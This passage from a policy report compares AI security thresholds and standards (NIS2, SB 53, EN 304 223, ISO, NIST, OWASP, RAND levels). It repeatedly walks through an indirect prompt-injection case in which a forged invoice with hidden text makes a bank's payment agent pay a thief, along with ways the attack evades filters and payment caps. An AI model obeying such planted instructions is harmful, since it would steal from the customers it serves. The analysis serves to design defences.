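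"Past exposure" also covers more than attacks on machine learning. Of the 24 respondents who said that someone had got around their AI systems, only five described such an attack. In one of those cases, employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Six other respondents described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

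Companies may add defences after an attack, as the major breach victims that Gordon and colleagues studied did. Companies with more defences may also notice more attacks. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Grosse and colleagues also collected their survey answers before companies began giving language models access to email and payments, so their results may not hold for today's agents.

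The result for maturity is more useful to a regulator than the result for size. It suggests that organisations that have just started using AI protect it least, and these can include large ones, such as a bank with 30,000 employees.

### Employees and turnover

A threshold can be reasonable even if it does not predict which companies are careless, because large companies can afford more security and their failures often hurt more people. But every threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it, so it helps to consider what they would change to do so. If those changes also make them safer, the threshold partly achieves the rule's purpose even for companies the rule does not cover.

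Whether the EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, covers a company usually depends on both its sector and its size. In listed sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, it generally covers companies that have at least 50 employees, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. In the most critical sectors, companies generally face closer supervision if they have at least 250 employees, or if their turnover exceeds €50 million and their balance sheet exceeds €43 million. NIS2 also covers some organisations regardless of size, including a country's only provider of an essential service.

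These tests are simple because a company can count its employees and read its own accounts, and an outsider can usually check both. The list of sectors is also a rough guide to harm, since a failure at a power company is usually worse than one at a furniture shop.

Whether the directive covers an organization does not depend on its use of AI. A hospital with 2,000 employees is covered whether or not it uses AI to read scans. The directive also does not list AI model development as a sector, so it covers a frontier developer only if the company also does something that is listed, such as providing cloud services.

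Headcount is also a flawed test because a company that hands more of its operations to AI agents needs fewer employees, so it could drop below a threshold of 50 just when it depends most on AI. Turnover does not have this flaw, but neither test rewards a company for becoming safer. For example, a company can stay below the headcount threshold by stopping hiring at 49 employees, without improving its security.

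### Computing power and revenue

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding these duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. An analysis for the California Assembly describes lighter reporting duties for developers that meet only the computing threshold.

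The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but it measures sales, not resources. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no sales yet would have only the lighter duties, even if its model weights were among the most dangerous.

The computing test is based on the assumption that more computation produces a more capable and therefore more dangerous model. When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep", meaning that the test would cover more companies over time as cheaper computing and continued investment pushed more models over the threshold.

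Developers have since found ways to get more from the same computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the figure can be fairly compared with the law's threshold.

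This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Replying to backslashN, another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. But duties tied to a particular frontier model, such as the report due at its release, would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold. The law would not cover a competitor that kept all its models below 10^26, even if they were just as capable.

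The gap will probably widen. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. The law would then cover the first company to reach that capability but not later ones, even though using less computation would not make their models less dangerous.

California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out criteria for the review, which favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. Developers can readily estimate computing power before training, since they have to plan and pay for it, but outsiders have a harder time verifying it. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models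 have typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them could have placed a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues proposes tiers based on computing power, with stricter security for models in higher tiers. Tiers avoid the sudden jump from light to heavy duties that a single threshold creates. But if the boundaries stay fixed, equally dangerous models will fall into lower and lower tiers as algorithms improve.

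Lowering the computing-power threshold to 10^25 would restore some coverage, but it would also include models that pose no threat. Including them is acceptable if the rule only requires developers to test those models, but much less so if it requires defences against a foreign intelligence service. Computing power is therefore better used to decide which models to examine closely than to settle how well each should be protected.

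### What the model can do

A model's capabilities are a better guide to whether it is worth stealing than the amount of computation used to train it. A regulator could require strong protection for any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers, however little computation it took to train.

The main difficulty is timing, because a developer can only test a capability once the model has it, and by then the weights can already be stolen. Setting up secure buildings and networks takes much longer than running the tests, so a developer would need to predict the result and prepare for it. It might have an incentive to predict that nothing dangerous will emerge.

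Pretraining loss could help predict how capable a model will be. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what a thief could do with them.

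Pachocki's proposal concerns how fast developers should advance. For security, loss would be more useful as an early warning. If a model's loss during training is lower than expected, its developer would strengthen the protection of its weights before dangerous abilities appear. Capability tests could then confirm that level of protection or allow a lower one. Outsiders would have to run or check those tests, because the developer saves money if its model looks harmless.

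A regulator can learn much less about deployers from a model's capability. The example bank rents the same model as thousands of other companies, most of which do not let the model make payments.

### What a failure could do

For deployers, the most relevant test is possible harm. This test also follows most directly from the economics, since the case for intervention rests on losses to other people. SB 53 requires developers to address catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. However, it does not use this measure of harm to decide which companies to cover.

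A regulator can rarely observe potential harm, and a company that estimates the harm it could cause has a reason to underestimate it. The authority a company gives its AI is easier to check. An inspector can look at how much money an agent can move without a person's approval, which records it can read, and whether it can change a machine's settings. A rule could apply, for instance, to any company whose agents can pay out more than €1 million a day.

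This threshold also gives companies the best way to avoid the rule, because they would have to reduce the possible harm. If the example bank capped its agent's payments below €1 million a day, it would limit what a thief could steal. A company might cheat by splitting one agent into ten with separate caps, so the rule would have to add the caps together. Authority is still an imperfect guide, because an AI system that only gives advice can do great damage if doctors or engineers follow the advice without checking it.

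The tests produce very different results for four invented companies. The example bank has 30,000 employees. A supermarket chain has 20,000 and uses AI only to suggest staff rotas. A biology start-up has 40 employees and $5 million in revenue, and has used 10^24 operations to train a specialised model that could help someone make a pathogen. The fourth company is a frontier developer with billions in revenue and one model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

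| Threshold | Example bank | Supermarket chain | Biology start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 employees | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^26 operations, with or without $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Dangerous capability in its own model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Serious harm to others if security fails | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

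The table assumes that someone has judged the harm correctly, which makes the last row look ideal. In practice, judging harm requires skilled officials, who may disagree about the same company.

### Small companies with dangerous models

The start-up is the hardest case for any rule aimed at large companies, and it may have a weaker private motive for security than a large developer. Suppose the company is worth $20 million, which is the most its owners can lose, and the theft of its model could cost the world $1 billion. With the same assumptions as before (v = 0.5 and α = 1), the Gordon–Loeb formula gives a best security budget of about $2.2 million for the owners. For society, the best budget is about $21.4 million, more than the company is worth.

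No fine or standard could make the start-up find that money. If it had to meet the full requirement, it would need to raise more from investors, keep its model on the systems of a company that can protect it, or not train the model. Exempting it for being small would leave the public with the same risk as exempting a large developer with the same model. The exemption makes sense only if small companies rarely have such models, and better algorithms are making it less likely that this is true.

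A milder version of this problem affects small deployers. A payments company with 30 employees may run agents for hundreds of shops, and an attacker who takes over those agents could reach every shop's account. The company's headcount doesn't reflect that risk. NIS2 partly addresses such cases by covering some services regardless of size, but lawmakers have to identify each kind of service in advance.

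### Large companies with trivial AI

Rules based on size also require too much of the supermarket chain, where tampering with the rota software might leave a few shops short of cashiers on a Saturday. In the UK survey, more than half of large businesses did not report having adopted any AI tools, so requiring all of them to install AI-specific defences would have covered many with no AI to protect. A small utility or manufacturing company told DSIT that its only AI was a heavily restricted chatbot on its website, and the same could be true of a company a hundred times its size.

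But a large company that thinks it uses little AI may be wrong. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of the security incidents in IBM's 2026 study involved it, more than twice the previous year's share, and over two-thirds of organisations had no process for limiting it. An employee at the supermarket's head office might connect an unapproved agent to the company's email, giving it far more authority than the rota software has.

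Headcount is a sensible threshold for requiring companies to find out what AI they use. Rules could require large companies to list their AI systems, including the ones employees brought in themselves, and record what each can read, change or pay for. This would cost little compared with defending every system, and the list would show which systems have enough authority to need stricter protection.

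## Standards for securing AI in products and business operations

Once a company knows which of its AI systems have real authority, it can use several published standards to decide how to protect them. ETSI's European standard, EN 304 223, contains the fullest set of AI security duties among the finished standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish two standards on managing information security and AI. NIST is drafting American guidance, and OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, lists the ten main risks of applications built on language models. The example bank could follow any of these and still pay the forged invoice, but some would leave it much less exposed than others.

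### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a summary by the British trade association techUK. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Their adoption does not oblige any company to follow the standard. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so it does not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

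The standard assigns duties to roles, and one organisation can hold several. Developers create or adapt a model or a system, System Operators put it into use and maintain it, and Data Custodians control access to its data. The example bank holds all three roles because it built the agent, runs it and controls the account records the agent reads. The company that trained the underlying model is also a Developer, but the bank may still have more duties than its managers expect when they rent a model.

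The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions, the same number that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported for the earlier specification. In the final text, 49 provisions contain the word "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard. The other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. (Four of the 49 combine a requirement with a recommendation.)

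| Phase | Principle | Who is mainly responsible | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, Operators, Custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design the system for security | Developers, Operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, Operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, Operators | 1 | 4 |
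| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, Operators, Custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, Operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, Operators, Custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, Operators | 2 | 4 |
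| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Mostly Operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, Operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, Operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, Operators | 2 | 0 |

The wording is weakest for human oversight, testing and monitoring, the controls most likely to catch an attack that the designers did not foresee. Only 4 of the 15 provisions under those three principles are requirements, compared with 45 of the other 57 provisions.

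The requirements for the bank begin before it builds anything. It must document why it wants the agent, what the security risks are and how it will reduce them. It must investigate its model supplier and give its staff training suited to their jobs. It must also manage the risk from model functions it does not need. For instance, if the agent only has to read text, a model that also interprets images gives attackers another way in.

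During development, the bank must keep an inventory of its AI assets and the connections between them, and separate its development environment from its other systems. It must publish a policy on how outsiders can report weaknesses, and write and test incident and recovery plans. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, instead of relying only on the supplier's test results. A company that chooses a poorly documented model, such as a free download from an unknown source, must justify the choice in writing, add controls to compensate, and share that documentation with users.

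After launch, the bank must tell customers how it uses their data and how the agent can fail. If the model's developer cannot fix a threat, it must tell the bank, which must tell its customers. This helps customers judge a product's security, which they cannot see for themselves, but a warning that every bank has to give would not show them which bank is safest. The bank must also pass on security updates, keep logs, and securely delete the relevant data and settings when it retires the agent.

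These provisions do not determine how much the bank must spend. Operators must apply controls to the risks they find, but they may consider "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance." The bank could spend the 2.16 million dollars that minimise its own costs, rather than the 5.32 million that would be best for society, and probably still conform if it documented its reasoning. The standard may help a company find precautions it has overlooked, but it does little to make the company account for other people's losses. Only one provision mentions "Affected Entities", the role that covers people who may never use the system, and it recommends, but does not require, helping them during and after an incident.

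The standard also covers model weights only briefly. Developers must put "proportionate" protections in place where weights could be confidential, but the standard does not define "proportionate". This requirement may be enough for a retailer that has adapted a small model, but a frontier developer needs something more specific, such as RAND's security levels.

### Certifying how a company is managed

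A management-system standard sets out how an organisation makes policies, assigns duties and reviews risks. ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, does this for information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there and chooses its controls. It then compares its choices with a list of 93 reference controls and justifies the ones it leaves out. Afterwards, it carries out internal audits and management reviews and corrects any problems it finds.

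ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same cycle to AI and lists 38 reference controls. It covers fairness and transparency as well as security. It also requires a company to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, so managers have to consider losses that do not appear in the company's accounts, though they still decide what to do about them.

Independent auditors can certify a company against both standards. A certificate usually lasts three years, with annual audits in between. Customers can look for a certificate, but it does not measure how well any particular product resists attack. The bank could obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its data centres but not the payment agent, so a business customer would need to check the certificate's scope as well as the name of the standard.

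Although ISO/IEC 27001 lacks AI-specific content, it may still improve AI security at many large deployers, because many AI breaches begin with ordinary weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42001 would be more useful to a company where nobody knows who is responsible for the AI. Neither standard would require the bank to cap its agent's payments.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is working on two connected projects. One, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework contains 106 desired outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The draft gives each outcome a priority for AI security, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational).

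To secure its AI, for example, a company should give high priority to finding out which business results depend on AI systems and telling the relevant teams, and moderate priority to adding AI to its formal statements of how much risk it will accept. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and expect companies to adjust it. They assume a company already has a cybersecurity programme. The profile could help such a company decide where to start, but an inspector would struggle to enforce it because two companies could follow it and do quite different things.

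The second project, a set of control overlays, goes into more detail. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects the ones that suit a particular use and explains how to apply them. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) covered predictive AI, with two example uses: forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. For least privilege, which means giving every person and program only the access they need, NIST advises companies to consider a separate identity for each training pipeline and service, and to restrict service accounts to specific data and computers. NIST assumes that a company already has its standard controls for systems where a failure would do moderate harm, so the overlay adds to a long list of other work.

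Neither project is close to a final text. NIST stopped taking comments on the draft profile in January 2026 and held a workshop the same month, where participants raised the profile's stability over time among other concerns, according to NIST's report on the event. After three more working sessions in April and May, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". For the overlays, NIST planned to publish the first drafts by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. But in October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and the January outline. (The new name follows an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

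The planned series starts with AI used for prediction, such as forecasting when a pump will fail, and ends with a volume on AI agents. A company that has given an agent access to its payment system will therefore wait longest for advice.

### OWASP's list and the standards for the AI Act

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is much shorter and more practical. Its 2025 edition lists prompt injection first, and also covers leaks of sensitive information, weak suppliers, poisoned data and models, unsafe use of a model's output, leaked system prompts, weaknesses in the databases that models search, misinformation, and uncontrolled use of computing resources. The remaining risk, "excessive agency", matters most for the bank. An agent has excessive agency when it can use functions it does not need, has permissions that are too broad, or can take serious actions without anyone's approval.

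OWASP's remedies are specific enough for an engineer to build. It recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and that the system carrying out an action check whether it is allowed instead of relying on the model's output. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for agents, which begins with attacks that hijack an agent's goals. Nobody certifies companies against either list, and neither has a pass mark.

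The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing another set of standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on cybersecurity (draft prEN 18282). The Act's cybersecurity duties for "high-risk" systems cover poisoned data and models, inputs designed to make a model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. An AI system that the bank uses to judge customers' creditworthiness normally would, while an agent that pays customers' bills probably would not, however much money it could move. Even a very good harmonised standard might therefore not cover the bank's most exposed system.

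| Standard | Scope | Level of detail | Can outsiders certify it? | Cost of the text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | AI models and systems, from design to disposal | 72 provisions, mostly processes and broad results | ETSI has published assessment guidance, but the standard creates no certificate | Free | Final (2025) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security in a chosen part of an organisation | A management process and 93 reference controls | Yes | Paid, plus audit fees | Final (2022) |
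| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI, including security | A management process and 38 reference controls | Yes | Paid, plus audit fees | Final (2023) |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity programmes in any organisation that AI affects | 106 outcomes with priorities | No | Free | Preliminary draft |
| AI control overlays | Five uses of AI, including agents | Individual controls with advice | No | Free | Outline of one volume |
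| OWASP Top 10 | Applications built on language models | Ten risks with technical remedies | No | Free | 2025 edition |

### How the forged invoice gets through

The attack on the example bank has four steps. The agent reads the invoice, the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, the agent orders a payment to the thief's account, and the payment system sends the money. A defence at any step could stop the theft, and EN 304 223 has provisions relevant to each one.

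The provision that applies when the agent reads the invoice requires the bank to check and clean data and inputs. The bank could comply by removing white text on a white background. The thief could then write in ordinary black type that the company has changed its bank details and customers should use the new account. Honest businesses send the same message when they change banks, so a filter cannot identify the fraud from the wording alone.

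At the second step, the bank must ensure that its system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI's definition of such attacks includes inputs crafted to produce unintended results, so it covers prompt injection. No company can guarantee that its system will withstand every such attack, so an assessor would probably accept good test results. If the bank's defences stop 99% of injections, a thief who sends 100 different versions, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

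The bank might also fail to test for this attack. The provision on threat modelling requires companies to analyse threats and recommends that they include AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". The last two are ways to extract information about the training data. Indirect prompt injection, the attack in the invoice, is named only in the introduction. A careful security team would include it anyway, but one that considered only the provision's examples would miss it.

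At the third step, the agent may have only the permissions "required for functionality". The agent pays bills, including bills from tradesmen the customer has never paid before, so the bank can argue that the agent needs permission to pay new accounts. Asking the customer to confirm the payment would help much more, especially if the app showed the name of the account holder. But human oversight is only a recommendation. A firmer provision requires technical measures to support human oversight, but only "where human oversight is a risk control", so a bank that never chose oversight as a control would not have to build them.

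The bank has to keep logs, so it will be able to trace the theft afterwards. But it does not have to analyse them, and might learn of the theft only when the tradesman complains about an unpaid bill. Its incident plan should help it respond, but the standard does not require it to refund the customer. The attack would still work against a bank that met all 49 requirements but followed none of the 23 recommendations.

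The other standards can fail in similar ways:

| Standard | What calls for a defence | How the bank could comply on paper and still lose the money |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls on access, monitoring and security testing | Its risk assessment treats the agent as ordinary software and never considers instructions in invoices |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assessment of AI risks and effects on people, and monitoring in use | Managers record the risk, judge it acceptable and sign the form |
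| Cyber AI Profile | The outcome that access permissions follow least privilege | The agent can reach only the payment system, but can pay anyone through it |
| AI control overlays | Least privilege, and checks for unauthorised commands in inputs | The check looks for computer commands and finds an ordinary sentence |
| OWASP Top 10 | Human approval for high-impact actions | The bank defines payments under €500 as low-impact, and the thief asks for €490 |

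The overlay outline covers predictive AI and applies only loosely to the bank's agent, but its advice on commands shows a difficulty that the volume on agents will have to address. NIST compares the check to detecting SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Database commands have a fixed grammar, and programmers can keep them separate from the data. But in the text that a language model reads, a request to pay someone looks the same whether it comes from the customer or a thief.

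In the OWASP case, the bank loses at most €500 per forged invoice, while in the others the thief might empty the account. Limiting an agent's authority is therefore more valuable than another requirement to assess its risks. A regulator basing a rule on EN 304 223 could keep most of the text and make a few recommendations mandatory for agents that can move money, starting with human approval, independent testing and log analysis.

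### NIST's proof about guardrails

Better filters would make the bank safer, but Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, argues mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no filter can ever be complete. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof, and NIST publicised it in June 2026. According to NIST's announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, so companies should replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating.

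The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It begins with a policy that marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. The proof also uses a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.

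For an unacceptable prompt x and a number n, consider this statement:

T(x): every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, so T(x) must be true for infinitely many of them.

A program could search through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker confirms T(x). It would consist of fixed code and the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. If it ever output a prompt, a program much shorter than a million bits would have produced that prompt, so T(x) would be false. But the checker never confirms a false statement, so the search must run forever. The checker can never confirm T(x) for any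 prompt, although T(x) is true for infinitely many.

This version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. A second version covers real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. In both, the checker is fixed and the attack arrives as a prompt. The proof does not depend on how the AI works, and it does not show how to find a successful attack.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. T(x) concerns the length of the shortest program that produces the prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, the theorem also applies to a filter that rejects every prompt, which would be useless but which no attack could get past. If prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of the harmful ones would also work in principle, but in practice it would be impossibly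 long. Lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 10^143 strings of 100 characters.

The practical warning still holds because the evidence for it does not depend on the theorem. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the text may not reveal which. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The bank should expect some injections to get through because attackers keep finding ones that work.

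A more recent theorem, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), concerns the opposite mistake. Any finite rulebook would leave some safe programs without approval, which would burden companies but would not by itself let an unsafe agent through.

Vassilev's proof also doesn't rule out firm guarantees about what an agent can do. Vassilev counts approval steps among the guardrails, but the argument is about checking prompts. Suppose the bank's payment software refuses any transfer over €500 until the customer confirms it in the app, and the agent cannot give that confirmation. Text in an invoice cannot change that rule. The software could have a bug, but engineers can test a simple rule like this far more thoroughly than a model's response to every possible sentence.

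### What a certificate can cover

NIST's announcement recommends that companies use red teams to look for successful attacks before criminals do, and update their guardrails based on what the teams find. It also recommends limiting the damage from successful attacks and recovering quickly. Vassilev's goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

The bank can best make such attacks unprofitable by combining payment limits with monitoring. In an invented example, a thief spends €20,000 finding an injection that works, and each forged invoice brings in €2,000. If the bank notices and blocks the attack after 40 payments, the thief makes a profit of €60,000. If the bank also caps unconfirmed payments at €200, the same 40 payments bring in only €8,000, and the thief loses €12,000. With the cap but no monitoring, the thief would break even after 100 payments and could then make a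 profit.

A certificate based on one round of testing would miss much of this. It might show that the agent resisted a thousand known attacks in March, but by April criminals may have new ones and the supplier may have changed the model. EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The yearly audits under the ISO standards are better than a single inspection, but a year is a long time between checks on an agent that strangers can write to every day.

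Some features last long enough to certify. An assessor can confirm that the payment cap exists and that the agent cannot raise it, and the finding holds until someone changes the software. For the rest, the assessor could check how often the bank looks for new attacks, how many days it takes to block one, and whether it tests every update against the attacks it already knows. The certificate could lapse when the bank changes the model, connects a new tool or raises the cap. This would cost more than a one-off test, and the bank would have to pay for it as long as it kept the agent.

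The bank's monitoring would not protect other banks that rent the same model. Vassilev warns that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, they soon exploit it in others. The bank could help by reporting each new attack to the model's developer, but most of the benefit would go to its competitors. EN 304 223 requires the developer to tell the bank about threats the developer cannot fix, but it does not require the bank to report attacks it discovers to the developer.

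## Standards for protecting the most capable models from theft

The example bank could defend itself by making fraud unprofitable, because the thief wanted a profit. A government that wants a frontier model's weights does not need one, and it can outspend any criminal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and an alleged $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. Each attack also costs a state less than an outsider would guess, because the state has already paid for tools and staff that it can use against many targets.

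Baseline standards are not designed to stop the most capable attackers. ETSI's standard calls only for "proportionate" protection of weights, and ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company choose its controls from its own risk assessment. RAND accepts that flexible frameworks suit companies that are mainly protecting their own money. But two companies can follow the same framework and disagree widely about what would stop a given attacker, which matters much more when the public bears part of the loss.

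### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposes a common scale of security levels based on the attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and asked the experts what each group could do. They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level that requires it. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

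| Level | Attacker it should resist | Main protections added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular updates, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews, funded incident response |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, software that lets staff use the model but makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
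| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing means processing data inside a protected part of a chip that the rest of the computer cannot read. Encryption normally protects a model's weights in storage or in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs.

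The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer could meet every SL2 requirement and still lose its model to one employee. The definition of SL5 is more modest than its list of protections suggests. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop the attackers that level addresses, while a system at SL5 only has to support a plausible claim that it would stop most of the attackers SL5 addresses.

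The independent layers guard against the failure of any one defence. If each layer stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently of the others, one attempt in 100 would get through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight. But real layers share buildings, suppliers and administrators, so one corrupt administrator might defeat several at once. A company also can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. For example, excellent encryption does not help much if there is a poorly protected copy of the weights elsewhere.

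Stealing a frontier model's weights means moving terabytes of data, so limits on outgoing data can slow the theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were very useful and did almost no harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were both ineffective and harmful.

A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights far more when it applies to each server than when it applies to the whole system. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and a million customers are each receiving 50 bytes of text per second. Together they need 50 megabytes per second, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights in about 11 hours. But if each server handles only 100 customers, the developer can cap it at 5 kilobytes per second without customers noticing. Copying the weights through that server would then take almost 13 years. The developer would still have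 to watch for many servers leaking at once.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator could therefore require SL2 with some confidence, but an SL4 requirement would rest on contested judgements. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

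Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. SL5, which RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve, would take at least five years and need government help. A developer that started in mid-2026 would therefore reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, several generations of models later. These estimates do not cover cost, but RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly with each level. At SL4 and SL5, much of the cost would be lost productivity, and the experts' estimates of that loss varied widely.

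Even SL5 would leave some of a developer's secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five parallel security levels for the techniques and know-how that make models better. Unlike weights, these are not in a single file, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data does not prevent.

### What developers have promised

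Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for all frontier developers. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards it already uses.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
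| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research projects, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic says it cannot commit unconditionally and alone to the recommendations in the last column. It has made separate commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following those recommendations.

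Anthropic's earlier policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was stricter. It described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause if those measures were not ready in time. Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

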